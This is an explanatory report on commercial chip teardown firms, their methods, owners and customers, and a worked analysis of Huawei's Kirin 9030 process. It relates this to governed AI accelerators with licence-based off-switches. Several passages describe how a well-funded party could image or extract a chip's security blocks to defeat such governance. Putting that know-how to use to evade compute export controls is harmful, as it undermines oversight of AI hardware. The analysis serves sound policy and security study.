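# Commercial chip teardown firms and what their work implies for governed AI accelerators

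## What a chip teardown is and what it can look for

A chip teardown is the disassembly of a finished semiconductor product to find out which parts it contains, how they were made, or what their circuits do. Engineers also call this reverse engineering. Analysts buy a chip, remove its casing with acid or a milling tool, cut or strip the silicon inside, and photograph the exposed surfaces under electron microscopes. This process destroys the chip. Chip factories use the same kinds of instruments to monitor production and find out why chips fail. A small group of firms uses them to examine other companies' products and sells the results. The best known is TechInsights, which found in 2023 that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had used a 7 nm process to make a chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone.

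### From the package to the transistors

The outer part of a chip is its package, a casing (usually plastic) that protects the silicon and connects it to a circuit board. The package contains the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits.

Large processors now often contain several dies. Lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light, can expose only about 800 square millimetres at a time, and small dies are easier to make without defects than large ones. *Intel Delivers Cutting-Edge Process Technologies to the Data Center with Intel 18A* (Ranade, Pant and colleagues, 2024) describes a server processor that combines dies from different generations of manufacturing technology, and says the same packaging methods can join dies from different factories. A teardown of such a product has to analyse each die separately, because findings about how one die was made may not apply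 to the others.

The circuits on a die lie in layers. The bottom layer contains the transistors, the electrical switches that do the computing. Nvidia's H100 AI chip has 80 billion of them. A stack of metal wiring sits above the transistors, with insulation between the levels and short vertical connectors, called vias, that join one level to the next. *Scaling induced temperature rise in the BEOL* (2023), from the Belgian research centre imec, describes a stack of up to 15 metal layers, divided into local, intermediate and global wiring. Local wires link neighbouring transistors, so they have to run nearly as close together as the transistors themselves. Global wires, at the top, carry power and signals over long distances, so makers build them thick to reduce their resistance.

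Some stacks are taller still. Intel's "Intel 4" process has 18 metal layers, according to WikiChip's *A Look At Intel 4 Process Technology*. In two of the lower layers, the wires repeat every 45 nanometres, a distance called the pitch. The top two layers are thick metal. An analyst may have to handle a wide range of sizes in one sample. In *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering* (2009), Torrance and James measured a Texas Instruments phone chip whose metal layers ran from 0.15 to 1.4 micrometres thick, while the insulating film under its transistor gates was 2.2 nanometres thick, less than one six-hundredth of the thickness of the thickest wire.

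Since the first integrated circuits, chips had been built with transistors at the bottom and all the wires above, and the silicon underneath served mainly as a support. Intel's 18A process departs from this order by moving the coarse power wiring to the back of the die. Tiny vertical channels connect that wiring to the transistors in each standard cell, a small ready-made logic circuit of fixed height that designers tile into larger blocks. Intel's technology brief (2026) describes 18A as the first foundry process to use this arrangement in high-volume manufacturing. Because the transistors of an 18A chip lie between two stacks of metal, an analyst has to go through one of the stacks to see them.

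### Why analysts measure pitches

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, after a length, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. But most of the critical features of a "7 nm" transistor are considerably larger than 7 nm.

The node number once described real dimensions. For decades, the length of a transistor's gate (the electrode that switches it on and off) was about equal to half the pitch of the metal wires, and that shared figure named the node (Moore, *The Node Is Nonsense*, 2020). Makers shrank both dimensions by about 30 percent with each generation, which halved the area of a circuit (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). In the mid-1990s they began shrinking gates faster than wiring, so that the "130 nm" node had 70 nm gates. Later, gate lengths shrank more slowly than the node numbers. Intel's 22 nm transistors of 2011 had gates 26 nm long, a metal half-pitch of 40 nm and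 silicon fins 8 nm wide.

Engineers who want a physical measure use two pitches instead. The contacted gate pitch is the smallest distance from one transistor's gate to the next, and the metal pitch is the smallest distance from one wire to the next. Their product is a good estimate of the smallest area a transistor can occupy. For the "5 nm" generation, Moore quotes an industry road map with a gate pitch of 48 nm and a metal pitch of 36 nm, which gives 1,728 square nanometres. Pitches also suit microscopy because the features repeat, so an analyst can reduce the error by measuring across many repeats and dividing by their number.

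An analyst who measures only gate pitch can still miss a new process generation. Intel 4, Intel 3 and Intel 18A all have a gate pitch of 50 nm, according to *Intel details 18A process technology* (Tom's Hardware, 2025). The pitch of the lowest metal layer is slightly looser in 18A, at 32 nm compared with 30 nm in the other two. But the high-performance standard cell shrank from 240 nm tall in Intel 3 to 180 nm in 18A. Multiplying cell height by gate pitch gives 12,000 square nanometres for Intel 3 and 9,000 for 18A. This implies a density gain of a third, close to the 1.3-fold improvement in chip density that Intel states for 18A over Intel 3.

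Even cell height can't always distinguish one process from another. Intel's 18A-P, the follow-on to 18A, keeps the same gate pitch and the same two cell heights (Design & Reuse, 2026), so telling the two apart takes other evidence, such as changes in the transistors or materials. So when analysts call a chip "7 nm", they mean that a set of its dimensions matches those of processes sold under that name.

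### The three grades of work

The word "teardown" covers three jobs of very different difficulty. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for scoring attacks that rely on reverse engineering, distinguishes system teardown, technology analysis and circuit extraction.

A system teardown identifies the parts inside a product. Analysts open the device, photograph the boards and list the components, sometimes using X-rays. When Torrance and James took apart an Apple iPod nano, they found that what looked like a single 64-gigabit memory chip was a pair of stacked packages, each containing four dies. A teardown like this can use up as little as one device, and TechInsights' *Industry-Leading Reverse Engineering*, the firm's description of its services, gives a timeframe of weeks for a high-level chip teardown.

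Technology analysis establishes a chip's dimensions, materials and manufacturing steps. The main evidence is the cross-section, a cut through all the layers of the die that analysts image from the side. They use a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which images surfaces over large areas, and a transmission electron microscope (TEM), which images through very thin slices at finer resolution. Torrance and James explain that a view from above gives little information about the process. Hepp and colleagues note that analysts can also identify which process the maker used by comparing the measurements with a database of known processes. The first cut can use up a single die, and the analysis also takes skilled time at expensive microscopes.

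Circuit extraction identifies a chip's circuits and how they connect. Analysts remove the layers one at a time (delayering), image each from above, join the images into a mosaic and trace the wires and vias between levels. This produces a netlist, a list of the circuit's components and the connections between them. Analysts must then work out what the circuit does, because the logic gates in a netlist aren't labelled as part of a processor core or a lock. Torrance and James estimate that extraction takes one sample for each metal layer and another for the transistor gates, with thousands of images per layer. TechInsights quotes several months for a full extraction.

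Success at one of these grades does not show that an analyst can succeed at the next. The difference between technology analysis and circuit extraction matters most here. Technology analysis examines the manufacturing process, which is much the same all over a die. The same gate pitch recurs millions of times, so a sliver can represent the whole, and an analyst who spoils one slice can cut another. Circuit extraction recovers which transistors connect to which. Those connections differ from place to place, so the analyst needs every relevant layer over the whole region of interest, in exact alignment. The region may be small, since a customer who cares about one block need not pay for the rest of the die, but missing data within it can leave the circuit's function unclear.

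Small mistakes also matter more in circuit extraction than in process analysis. A one-nanometre error in a measured pitch seldom changes the conclusion about a process, but one missed via can make the extracted circuit differ from the real one. In *SoK*, a survey of 187 peer-reviewed papers on hardware reverse engineering, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) list dust, leftover residue and over-etched patches among the ordinary causes of such errors. They conclude that a perfect extraction requires several samples of the same chip.

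Published work on circuit extraction lags behind the newest transistors. Karadağ and colleagues found that most of the papers that disclosed a node dealt with chips between 180 nm and 28 nm, nodes that makers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Four dealt with FinFETs, transistors with an upright fin of silicon, which came into production around 2012. None dealt with gate-all-around transistors, the newest type, in which the gate wraps the whole channel. Technology analysis does not have this lag. TechInsights offers to determine from a chip's structure whether its transistors are FinFETs or gate-all-around.

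The survey is good evidence about universities and weaker evidence about anyone else. Another 39 papers did not disclose their nodes, and commercial and government laboratories have little reason to publish their best work. TechInsights advertises circuit extraction down to single transistors. The survey therefore gives a lower bound on what is possible. Still, a sharp cross-section of the latest processor does not show that its circuits can be mapped. Extraction usually begins with a cross-section, because analysts have to know the material and thickness of each layer before they can remove it cleanly.

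### What a governed accelerator is

An AI accelerator is a chip, like the H100, that specialises in training and running AI models. A governed accelerator has built-in functions that limit, record or prove how people use it. The think tank CNAS made an early case for such chips in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), mainly as a way to enforce export controls. A smuggled chip that needed a periodically renewed "operating license" would be of little use once the renewals stopped.

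*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a detailed design for one such chip. The chip contains thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a minor but essential piece of logic, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. Each block holds a usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever has the authority to approve use. That party signs a licence for that number with a private key and returns it. The block checks the signature with a public key fixed in its circuitry and, if the signature is genuine, adds to the allowance. The random number stops the owner from reusing an old licence. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls, and the chip no longer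 computes correctly.

Petrie estimates that a block needs 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or half a percent of the number in an H100. An earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), puts a similar meter in firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip's functions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also allows for a milder penalty, in which the chip slows down when its licence expires. These are designs on paper. In November, Congress was still considering a bill to require location checks on advanced AI chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

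The blocks in Petrie's main design contain a public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one, so they hold no secret worth stealing. A teardown could still reveal where the blocks are and how they connect to the rest of the chip, since these are part of the physical layout. CNAS warned in 2024 that the makers of comparable commercial features do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

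A governed accelerator limits how its owner can use it. If anyone can pay to have a leading-edge chip imaged, that owner can too, so the chip's designer needs to know what can still be assumed hidden.

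## The firms, their customers and their products

The business of selling chip teardowns developed largely in Ottawa, Canada. In the 1980s MOSAID, a local memory-chip company, began taking apart memory devices and selling reports on them. The reports included detailed circuit schematics, according to *Intelligent move*, a profile in the local business newspaper OBJ of the firm that grew out of this work. The trade therefore began with circuit extraction, now the hardest kind of teardown work. Memory chips were a good place to start because they consist mostly of one small cell repeated many times, and chips of that period had only a few layers of wiring.

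MOSAID spun the group off in 1989 as Semiconductor Insights, which later took the name TechInsights. The firm began as a consultancy doing custom projects for clients. As the results accumulated, it began turning them into reports to sell to other customers, according to its company history.

Its strongest competitor was Chipworks, also in Ottawa. Torrance and James worked there when they wrote their 2009 survey of reverse engineering. The two firms had common roots, since Terry Ludlow, who founded Chipworks, had also played a central part in forming Semiconductor Insights. In June 2016 the firms announced a merger under the TechInsights name, in which the owners pooled their shares. TechInsights (2016) said the two firms' clients included 37 of the 50 largest owners of US patents.

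The merged company was small compared with the industry it studied. Sharecast's *Oakley Capital completes acquisition of TechInsights majority stake* gives combined 2016 revenue of $45 million and earnings of $12.6 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

### From custom projects to a library

Since then TechInsights has moved most of its business to subscriptions. Customers pay an annual fee for online access to its reports, images and cost estimates. Oakley Capital, the private equity firm that owns most of the company, reported on its page *TechInsights* (2022) that subscriptions and other recurring payments made up 65 percent of revenue by August 2022. A later Oakley Capital page gives both 80 percent and 65 percent, so the present share is uncertain.

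TechInsights also bought companies that study markets rather than chips. They include VLSI Research, a California firm that analyses the economics of the semiconductor industry, and Strategy Analytics, a Boston firm that covers consumer technology. CVC (2022), TechInsights' other private equity investor, announced the Strategy Analytics purchase in June 2022. Around the time of the VLSI Research deal, TechInsights had about 400 employees, half of them in the Ottawa area.

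The change to subscriptions affects who gets to see inside a chip. In a custom project, one client picks the chip and pays the whole cost. For its subscription library, TechInsights picks chips that many subscribers are likely to want, does the work once and sells the images many times. A new AI accelerator from a major maker is an obvious candidate, so detailed images of it will probably exist soon after release, even if nobody who wants to defeat its governance functions has ordered any. Someone who does want to defeat them may be able to get these images, as a first step, for the price of a subscription.

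This applies mainly to technology analysis. Many companies want to know how a competitor's transistors are built, but few want the full wiring of one block. Circuit extraction is therefore less suited to a shared library, and a customer who needs it will more often pay for it alone.

### The owners of TechInsights

Private equity funds buy companies to resell them after some years, and TechInsights has already been resold once. Oakley's Fund III bought a majority stake from the parent company, AXIO Group, in May 2017. Oakley Capital Investments' *Completion of TechInsights Acquisition* (2017) puts the fund's investment at $49.7 million. In December 2021, Fund III agreed to sell its stake, and Oakley's newer Fund IV agreed to take a majority stake alongside CVC's growth funds. Oakley funds were therefore both seller and buyer in the deal, which closed in March 2022.

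CVC published Oakley's statement that the sale would return about 18.8 times Fund III's investment, but that multiple is a poor guide to what TechInsights was worth. Oakley Capital Investments, a listed company that invests in Oakley's funds, had contributed £18.1 million to the 2017 purchase through Fund III. Oakley Capital Investments (2021) told shareholders that its share of the 2021 proceeds was about £60 million, a little over three times its contribution. Both figures can be right only if earlier payouts or refinancing made up the difference.

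TechInsights' owners were selling again by 2026. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) wrote in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* on June 14 that a sale was under way. They work for a competitor, SemiAnalysis, but the timing fits what Oakley partner Steven Tredget told investors in March. He said that four companies, most of them in Fund IV, had reached the stage at which Oakley looks for an exit, but he did not name them (MarketBeat, *Oakley Capital Investments H2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

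Oakley's later disclosures do not show that it completed a sale of TechInsights. *Oakley NAV grows as share price lags* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Oakley's listed company received only £10 million from investments in the first half of 2026, £6 million of it from refinancing a sailmaker. The listed company had put about £36 million into TechInsights through Fund IV, so a sale would have brought in far more. On August 27, the research firm QuotedData still counted TechInsights among Oakley's holdings, in a note that the listed company had paid for.

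In October, Oakley Capital Investments' *Partial Asset Sale and Q3 2026 Trading update* announced the sale of 23 percent of its interest in Fund IV and parts of its interests in four other funds. The buyers took over one investor's claims on the funds, but the funds kept the companies they owned, so this was not a sale of TechInsights. No buyer for TechInsights had been reported by early December 2026, so the sale process may still be running or the owners may have dropped it. A new majority owner would control the image library and could change who may subscribe to it.

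### Other suppliers

Yole Group, a French market-research firm, sells teardown reports that it used to publish under the name System Plus. The reports combine a system teardown with technology analysis and end with an estimate of the chip's manufacturing cost. Yole Group's *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s SoC in HUAWEI Mate 60 Pro* covers the same 7 nm chip as TechInsights' best-known finding. The analysts took the phone apart, examined the package with X-rays and imaged the transistors with a transmission electron microscope. They confirmed that the chip was made differently from its predecessor, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made with a 5 nm process. Yole called it an assumption that SMIC had made the new chip.

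To estimate a chip's cost, analysts reconstruct the manufacturing steps from the physical findings and estimate what it costs to process a whole wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many dies at once. They divide that by the number of working dies, then add packaging and other costs. The estimate is weakest on yield, the fraction of dies that work, because a shop-bought phone contains only a die that passed its tests and gives no direct evidence of how many others failed. Yole's table of contents accordingly lists its yield figures under "hypotheses".

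Firms in Japan and China do similar work. TechanaLye, in Tokyo, takes apart consumer electronics and has compared the die areas of Huawei phone processors from the 7 nm and 5 nm generations. Its work is close to a system teardown. Cellixsoft, in Beijing, sells circuit analysis, the hardest of the three grades, and the software for doing it. Domestic suppliers have become more important to Chinese buyers since China put TechInsights on its list of "unreliable entities" in 2025.

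### What it took to build a new laboratory

Oakley says TechInsights' business has high barriers to entry: patented processes, proprietary equipment, specialised staff and a unique database. Even so, SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm founded by Dylan Patel, announced in June 2026 that it had built a teardown laboratory in Oregon over the previous year and a half. The laboratory, called STEEL (SemiAnalysis Teardown Engineering & Evaluation Lab), already had paying customers for teardowns of data-centre chips. One job was a teardown of a stack that joined an electronic chip to an optical engine, which moves data as light.

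DAC's *Semi Analysis* (2026), the listing for a session at a chip-design conference, describes the laboratory's equipment. The laboratory prepares samples with mechanical and chemical tools and with focused ion beams, which cut away material at a chosen spot. It images them with optical microscopes, X-ray tomography, SEMs and TEMs, including one type that corrects for distortions from its own lenses. A detector identifies chemical elements by the X-rays they give off under the electron beam. The staff use this equipment to study everything from the layout of the package to the structure and materials of single transistors.

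Reports put the laboratory's cost at tens of millions of dollars, but the announcement gives no figure. SemiAnalysis is a private company without outside investors, so only Patel and his colleagues could confirm the amount. It is plausible, since one high-end TEM can cost several million dollars. It is also modest by the standards of AI computing, where a thousand H100 chips cost $30 million at their 2023 price of roughly $30,000 each. An organisation that can afford a large cluster of governed accelerators can probably afford a laboratory to examine them.

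However, SemiAnalysis already had a research business to pay for the laboratory and contacts across the chip industry to help it hire and find clients. A firm without these might need longer. STEEL has publicly shown technology analysis and die layouts, but neither its first report nor the conference listing offers a netlist, so its 18 months do not indicate how long it takes to learn circuit extraction.

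The team's money did not buy it a library of past results either. Its first public report covered the Kirin 9030, Huawei's successor to the chip in the Mate 60 Pro. To compare SMIC's latest process with an equivalent one from TSMC, the team had to take apart a budget phone processor and measure it. It had not torn down the previous Kirin, so it borrowed an image of that chip from Kurnal, an outside source of die photographs. TechInsights has decades of such comparisons on file. Of the barriers Oakley names, the database looks harder to copy than the equipment.

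Ahmad and Wagner, whose company wants TechInsights' customers, also used the announcement to criticise TechInsights. They wrote that it had faced "virtually no credible competition for decades" and had therefore spent too little on equipment. The claim about competition is wrong, since Chipworks competed with TechInsights until 2016 and Yole has sold a report on the chip that made TechInsights famous. They gave no figures for the claim about equipment. They also wrote that SemiAnalysis has the higher revenue, but much of that comes from selling research, so revenue is a poor measure of the two laboratories' relative size.

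### What a customer can buy

The cheapest useful product is often a floorplan, which is a photograph of the die with its main blocks outlined, labelled and measured. In an AI accelerator, these blocks would include the arithmetic units, the on-chip memory and the connections to other chips. Large blocks are fairly easy to recognise because memory forms regular grids and processor cores appear as repeated copies, but the labels are still interpretations. SemiAnalysis published its Kirin 9030 floorplan and many of its measurements for free, but kept its analysis of materials and manufacturing steps for paying subscribers.

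A process report goes further and gives the results of a technology analysis. It may include a process flow, which reconstructs the order in which the factory deposited, patterned and etched the layers. Analysts infer much of this from the finished structure, since some of the materials used in manufacturing are no longer present when the chip ships. Transistor characterisation covers the shape of the fins or channels, the gate materials and, in some studies, electrical measurements on individual transistors.

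Much of the firms' early work was gathering evidence for patent disputes. A patent claim lists the features of an invention, and to prove infringement the patent's owner generally has to show that the accused product has all of them. Analysts look for each feature in the chip and match their images to the wording of the claim. The grade of work depends on the claim, because a patent on the shape of a transistor may need only a cross-section, whereas a patent on a circuit requires extracting that circuit. Patent disputes are one reason a commercial market for circuit extraction exists, and they usually concern a small part of a chip. An attacker who wanted to understand one security block would need work of a similar scope.

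Finally, a customer can commission a teardown of a chip of its choice. TechInsights began with this kind of work, and SemiAnalysis invites enquiries by email. The results may stay private. For example, SemiAnalysis did not name the client for its optical-engine project or the company whose product it examined. A chip's designer may therefore never learn that someone paid to have the chip examined.

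Sellers seldom publish prices. Yole's page for its Kirin report shows none, and SemiAnalysis refers buyers to its sales staff. Dividing TechInsights' 2016 revenue by the more than 200 corporate customers it now reports gives about $225,000 a year per customer. This indicates only the order of magnitude, because the two figures come from different years and large clients surely pay far more than small ones. TechInsights' turnaround times are similarly imprecise, ranging from weeks to several months depending on the grade of work.

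### Who buys

Chipmakers are the main customers. Private Equity Wire reported that TechInsights' clients included the ten largest semiconductor companies when Oakley first invested in the firm in 2017. Product planners want to know what a competitor has built and what it probably cost. TechInsights also sells separate subscriptions to makers of chip-factory equipment. Jason Abt, its chief technology officer, compared teardowns to a carmaker buying a rival's latest model, and told OBJ that customers learn from the findings without blindly copying them.

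Law firms buy evidence for patent cases, and financial institutions buy analysis to guide their investments. Government agencies are also customers, but TechInsights does not name them. A government that restricts exports of chipmaking equipment could use a teardown to see what a restricted factory can still produce.

Demand for AI chips now helps to fund teardown work, and money in the trade is moving towards the kind of chip that would carry governance functions. Tredget credited TechInsights' growth in 2025 to strong renewals by existing subscribers and a more active semiconductor market, which he said came from orders for AI and data-centre chips. SemiAnalysis is concentrating on data-centre hardware for its major clients.

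Companies such as Intel and Qualcomm outsource chip teardowns. Abt said that they know how to do the work themselves but find it "by no means cost-effective", because TechInsights has already spent years learning the products of hundreds of manufacturers. If the specialist firms refused to examine governed accelerators, a large chipmaker or a government could still do so in its own laboratory, at a higher cost.

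## How a cross-section reveals the manufacturing process

When Huawei released its Mate 80 phones in late 2025, outside observers disagreed about which process SMIC had used to make the Kirin 9030 processor. Some thought SMIC had moved to a 5 nm or 6 nm process, while others suspected an improved version of N+2, the 7 nm process used for the Mate 60 Pro's chip. SMIC had published no road map that could settle the question, so someone had to cut the chip open to find out.

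On December 11, 2025, TechInsights announced in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* that the chip was made with a new process, N+3, which it described as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology. N+3 was still significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. The announcement gave no dimensions, because TechInsights reserves those for users of its platform. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis's laboratory, STEEL, published many of its own measurements of the chip. Ahmad and Wagner describe that work in enough detail to follow a sample from the phone to the conclusion.

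### From the phone to a thin slice

Analysts start with the package because they can X-ray it before they destroy anything. X-ray tomography combines views from many angles into a three-dimensional image. In the Kirin 9030, the processor die lies near the bottom of the package, beneath a sheet of organic material that carries wires. A separate memory package sits on top and holds two stacks of four dies. STEEL's analysts worked out the size of some of these dies from the X-ray images. That size and the memory's known capacity were consistent with about 0.3 gibibits per square millimetre, the density of a current process at the Chinese memory maker CXMT.

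The same step showed that a single phone may not represent the whole model. STEEL bought more than one Mate 80 Pro Max and found CXMT memory in some packages and Samsung memory in others. An analyst who examined only one phone would have reported only one supplier. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (Huawei Mate 80 Series) Advanced Packaging* (2026), which also used a Pro Max, describes the device as fully manufactured in China. That may be true of the processor in every phone, but the origin of the memory on top of it varies between phones.

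Next, analysts remove the memory, take the processor die out of its package and photograph it. The Kirin 9030's die measures about 140 square millimetres, nearly the same as that of its predecessor, the Kirin 9020, which SMIC made on N+2. Yet Huawei fitted in an extra processor core, more graphics units and larger caches (fast memory that keeps data close to the cores). The mid-sized processor cores hardly changed in design but took up about 22 percent less area. A 128-kibibyte cache array shrank from 0.0477 to 0.0392 square millimetres, or 18 percent.

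When a block shrinks this much but its function stays the same, the likely cause is a denser process. But an ordinary die photograph cannot show which dimensions changed. Visible light has wavelengths of roughly 400 to 700 nm, at least seven times the distance between the Kirin's transistor gates, so the gates blur together.

People sometimes name a process from a photograph anyway. In October 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 covered the first die photographs of the next Kirin, the 9050 Pro, which has two stacked dies (*华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝*, 2026). A commentator had concluded from the pictures that SMIC made the logic die on N+3 and the memory die on N+2. He may be right, but confirming it would take measurements that such pictures can't provide.

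Analysts studying a chip's manufacturing process use the die photograph mainly to decide where to cut. The location matters because designers can use more than one library of standard cells. TSMC's N6 process has a high-density library with two fins per transistor and a high-performance library with three. The high-performance cells drive more current but are larger, so an analyst who cut only through those would underestimate how densely the process can pack transistors. STEEL cut into all three types of processor core in the Kirin 9030 and found the same cell height in each. For comparison, it also cut into a core of the MediaTek Helio G99, a budget phone chip that TSMC makes on N6.

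Analysts need two slices, cut at right angles to each other, because they can measure a pitch only where they see the features end-on. The fins of the transistors run in parallel lines, and the gates cross them at right angles. The metal layers above, numbered from the bottom, alternate in direction, so M0 and M2 run parallel to the fins, while M1 and M3 run parallel to the gates.

One slice, the fin-cut, goes across the fins and shows the fin pitch, the cell height and the pitches of M0 and M2. The other, the gate-cut, goes across the gates and shows the gate pitch and the pitches of M1 and M3. Calculating density requires both slices because it uses the cell height and the gate pitch.

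### From images to dimensions

Many of STEEL's published transmission electron microscope images cover a strip 562.5 nm wide, about one twenty-thousandth of the die's width. Such a strip spans 17 pitches of the finest wires but only two complete cell heights. Cell height needs less averaging because a one-nanometre error is less than half a percent of the 228 nm cell height, but 3 percent of a single wire pitch.

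The table gives the main dimensions in nanometres. The N+3 and N6 figures come from STEEL's two teardowns. Most of the N+2 figures follow from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner state.

| Dimension (nm) | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Cell height | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| M0 pitch | 40 | 32.5 | about 40 |
| M1 pitch | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| M2 pitch | 42 | 40 | about 40 |
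| M3 pitch | 44 | 44 | about 40 |

Analysts can also learn what the structures are made of by using the microscope's X-ray detector to map where each chemical element lies. The map helps them identify the metals in the wires and gates, and the insulating films between them. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026) combines this materials analysis with both kinds of electron microscopy, from the transistors up through the wiring.

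In STEEL's teardown, element maps also showed that a cut aimed at the graphics units had missed the logic and landed in a block of memory beside it. The analysts had wanted to check whether Huawei used a different cell library in the graphics units. The image showed rows with three fins of one transistor type and five of the other, with every second row upside down, and they at first took this for an unusual logic library. Memory cells follow their own layout rules, so a "cell height" taken from this slice would have been meaningless as a measure of logic density.

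### Matching the dimensions to a process

TechInsights could compare the Kirin 9030 with N+2, which it had already studied in the Kirin 9000S. Its *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the manufacturing steps. TechInsights has not said publicly which features determined its conclusion about the Kirin 9030, but STEEL's measurements are enough to reconstruct the reasoning.

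The Kirin 9030's dimensions rule out TSMC's 5 nm process. *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, an article in the semiconductor newsletter Angstronomics, lists that process's gate pitch as 51 nm, its cell height as 210 nm and its M0 pitch as 28 nm, all well below the Kirin 9030's. An unchanged N+2 process is just as unlikely, because the Kirin 9030's gate pitch and cell height are both 9.5 percent smaller than N+2's.

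N6 and the Kirin 9030 have the same gate pitch, so the analyst has to tell them apart by other features. The clearest difference is in the M1 wires. The Kirin has three for every two gates, while N6 has one per gate. The Kirin also places the contact that connects each gate to the wiring directly above the working part of the transistor, which saves height, while N6 places it off to the side.

The chip also shares N+2's M3 pitch of 44 nm, its three-to-two ratio of M1 wires to gates, and the pitches of its two thick top layers, 1,920 and 4,600 nm. None of these features proves that SMIC made the chip. TSMC has also used the three-to-two ratio, and the upper layers depend partly on the chip's designer, which was Huawei in both cases. The case for SMIC rests partly on a fact from outside the laboratory, that Huawei lost access to TSMC's factories in late 2020.

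TechInsights' first study of this chip established which process SMIC had used. Its later *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs how SMIC carried out that process, with the dimensions of each layer and the full set of masks, the stencils through which a factory projects circuit patterns.

### Calculating transistor density

Gate pitch and cell height can be combined into a single figure for comparing processes, the number of transistors per square millimetre. The usual formula comes from Mark Bohr, then a senior process engineer at Intel, who revived an older measure in 2017. In *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, he rejected the simpler method of dividing a chip's transistor count by its area because the result depends heavily on design choices such as cache size.

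Bohr's formula is a weighted average of the transistor densities of two cells that occur in almost every design. A two-input NAND gate, a very small logic cell of four transistors, has a weight of 60 percent. A scan flip-flop, a large cell that stores one bit and has extra circuitry for testing the chip after manufacture, has a weight of 40 percent. The weights reflect the mix of small and large cells in typical designs.

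Both cells have the standard height, so only their widths are missing. Angstronomics gives a convention for modern processes: the NAND gate is 3 gate pitches wide, and the flip-flop fits 32 transistors into 19 gate pitches. With P for the gate pitch and H for the cell height, the calculation is:

Density = 0.6 × 4 ÷ (3 × P × H) + 0.4 × 32 ÷ (19 × P × H)

= (0.800 + 0.674) ÷ (P × H)

= 1.474 ÷ (P × H)

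For N+3, P × H is 57 × 228, or 12,996 square nanometres. A square millimetre contains a trillion square nanometres, so the result is 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. For N6, P × H is 57 × 240, or 13,680 square nanometres, and the result is 107.7 million.

Ahmad and Wagner published these same densities. They name Bohr's formula but not the cell widths they put into it, so the widths used here are inferred from the match. The inference is fairly safe because the same widths also reproduce their estimates for two possible successors to N+3. A gate pitch of 54 nm and a cell height of 198 nm give 137.8 million, and 53 nm and 170 nm give 163.6 million (using the unrounded constant, 1.4737).

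The density figures depend on how many transistors are counted in the flip-flop. *Leading Edge Logic Comparison* (Jones, 2018) uses the same cell widths but counts 36. On that count, N+3 is at 119.9 million and N6 is at 113.9 million, so N+3 is still about 5 percent denser. But comparing an N6 figure based on Jones's count with STEEL's published figure for N+3 would make N6 look slightly denser.

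Missing a detail of the layout can cause a larger error in the density estimate. Neighbouring cells in a row need a gap, called a diffusion break, to isolate them electrically. The older double break makes each cell one gate pitch wider than a single break does. TSMC's N7 has the same gate pitch and cell height as N6 but uses double breaks, and Angstronomics calculates its density at only 90.6 million transistors per square millimetre. An analyst could measure the gate pitch and cell height exactly and still get the density wrong by 19 percent. STEEL found single breaks in both N+3 and N6.

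The formula covers only logic and, as WikiChip points out, leaves out memory, analog circuits and the extra space that designers leave around hot parts of a chip. Huawei's own figure for the Kirin 9030 Pro, which IT之家 quotes from a paper by the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, is about 155 million transistors per square millimetre. Huawei evidently counts differently. Including memory would give a higher figure, since STEEL estimates that the densest memory cell on N+3 has six transistors in 0.026 square micrometres, or about 231 million per square millimetre.

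Measured dimensions have corrected published density figures before. Analysts and journalists had estimated the density of TSMC's 5 nm process at about 171 million transistors per square millimetre by multiplying the density of the 7 nm process by the improvement TSMC advertised. Angstronomics instead measured gate pitch and cell height on two microscope images from a teardown of an Apple processor by System Plus, now part of Yole Group, and got 137.6 million. Apple's first chip on the process averaged 134 million across the die, which is consistent with this lower figure. By this measure, N+3 is about 18 percent less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process, which fits TechInsights' conclusion of the previous December.

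### Inferring how the factory printed the wires

Some manufacturing steps leave traces in a finished chip's dimensions, although the chip contains no record of the machines that made it. DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm and can print wires at a pitch as small as about 80 nm in a single exposure. M0 on N+3 has a pitch of 32.5 nm, so if SMIC used DUV, it needed some way of multiplying the printed pattern.

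In one such method, the factory first prints temporary ridges at a pitch that DUV can achieve. It coats the sides of each ridge with a thin film and then removes the ridge, leaving two upright strips of film. This produces twice as many lines at half the pitch, and engineers call it self-aligned double patterning. If the factory repeats the process using the strips as ridges, it gets four lines for each one it printed, which is quadruple patterning.

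The pitches in the Kirin 9030 fit this scheme. The M2 wires have a 40 nm pitch, which one doubling can produce from ridges 80 nm apart. For M0, one doubling would require ridges 65 nm apart, which is too fine for a single DUV exposure. Two doublings require ridges only 130 nm apart, which are easy to print.

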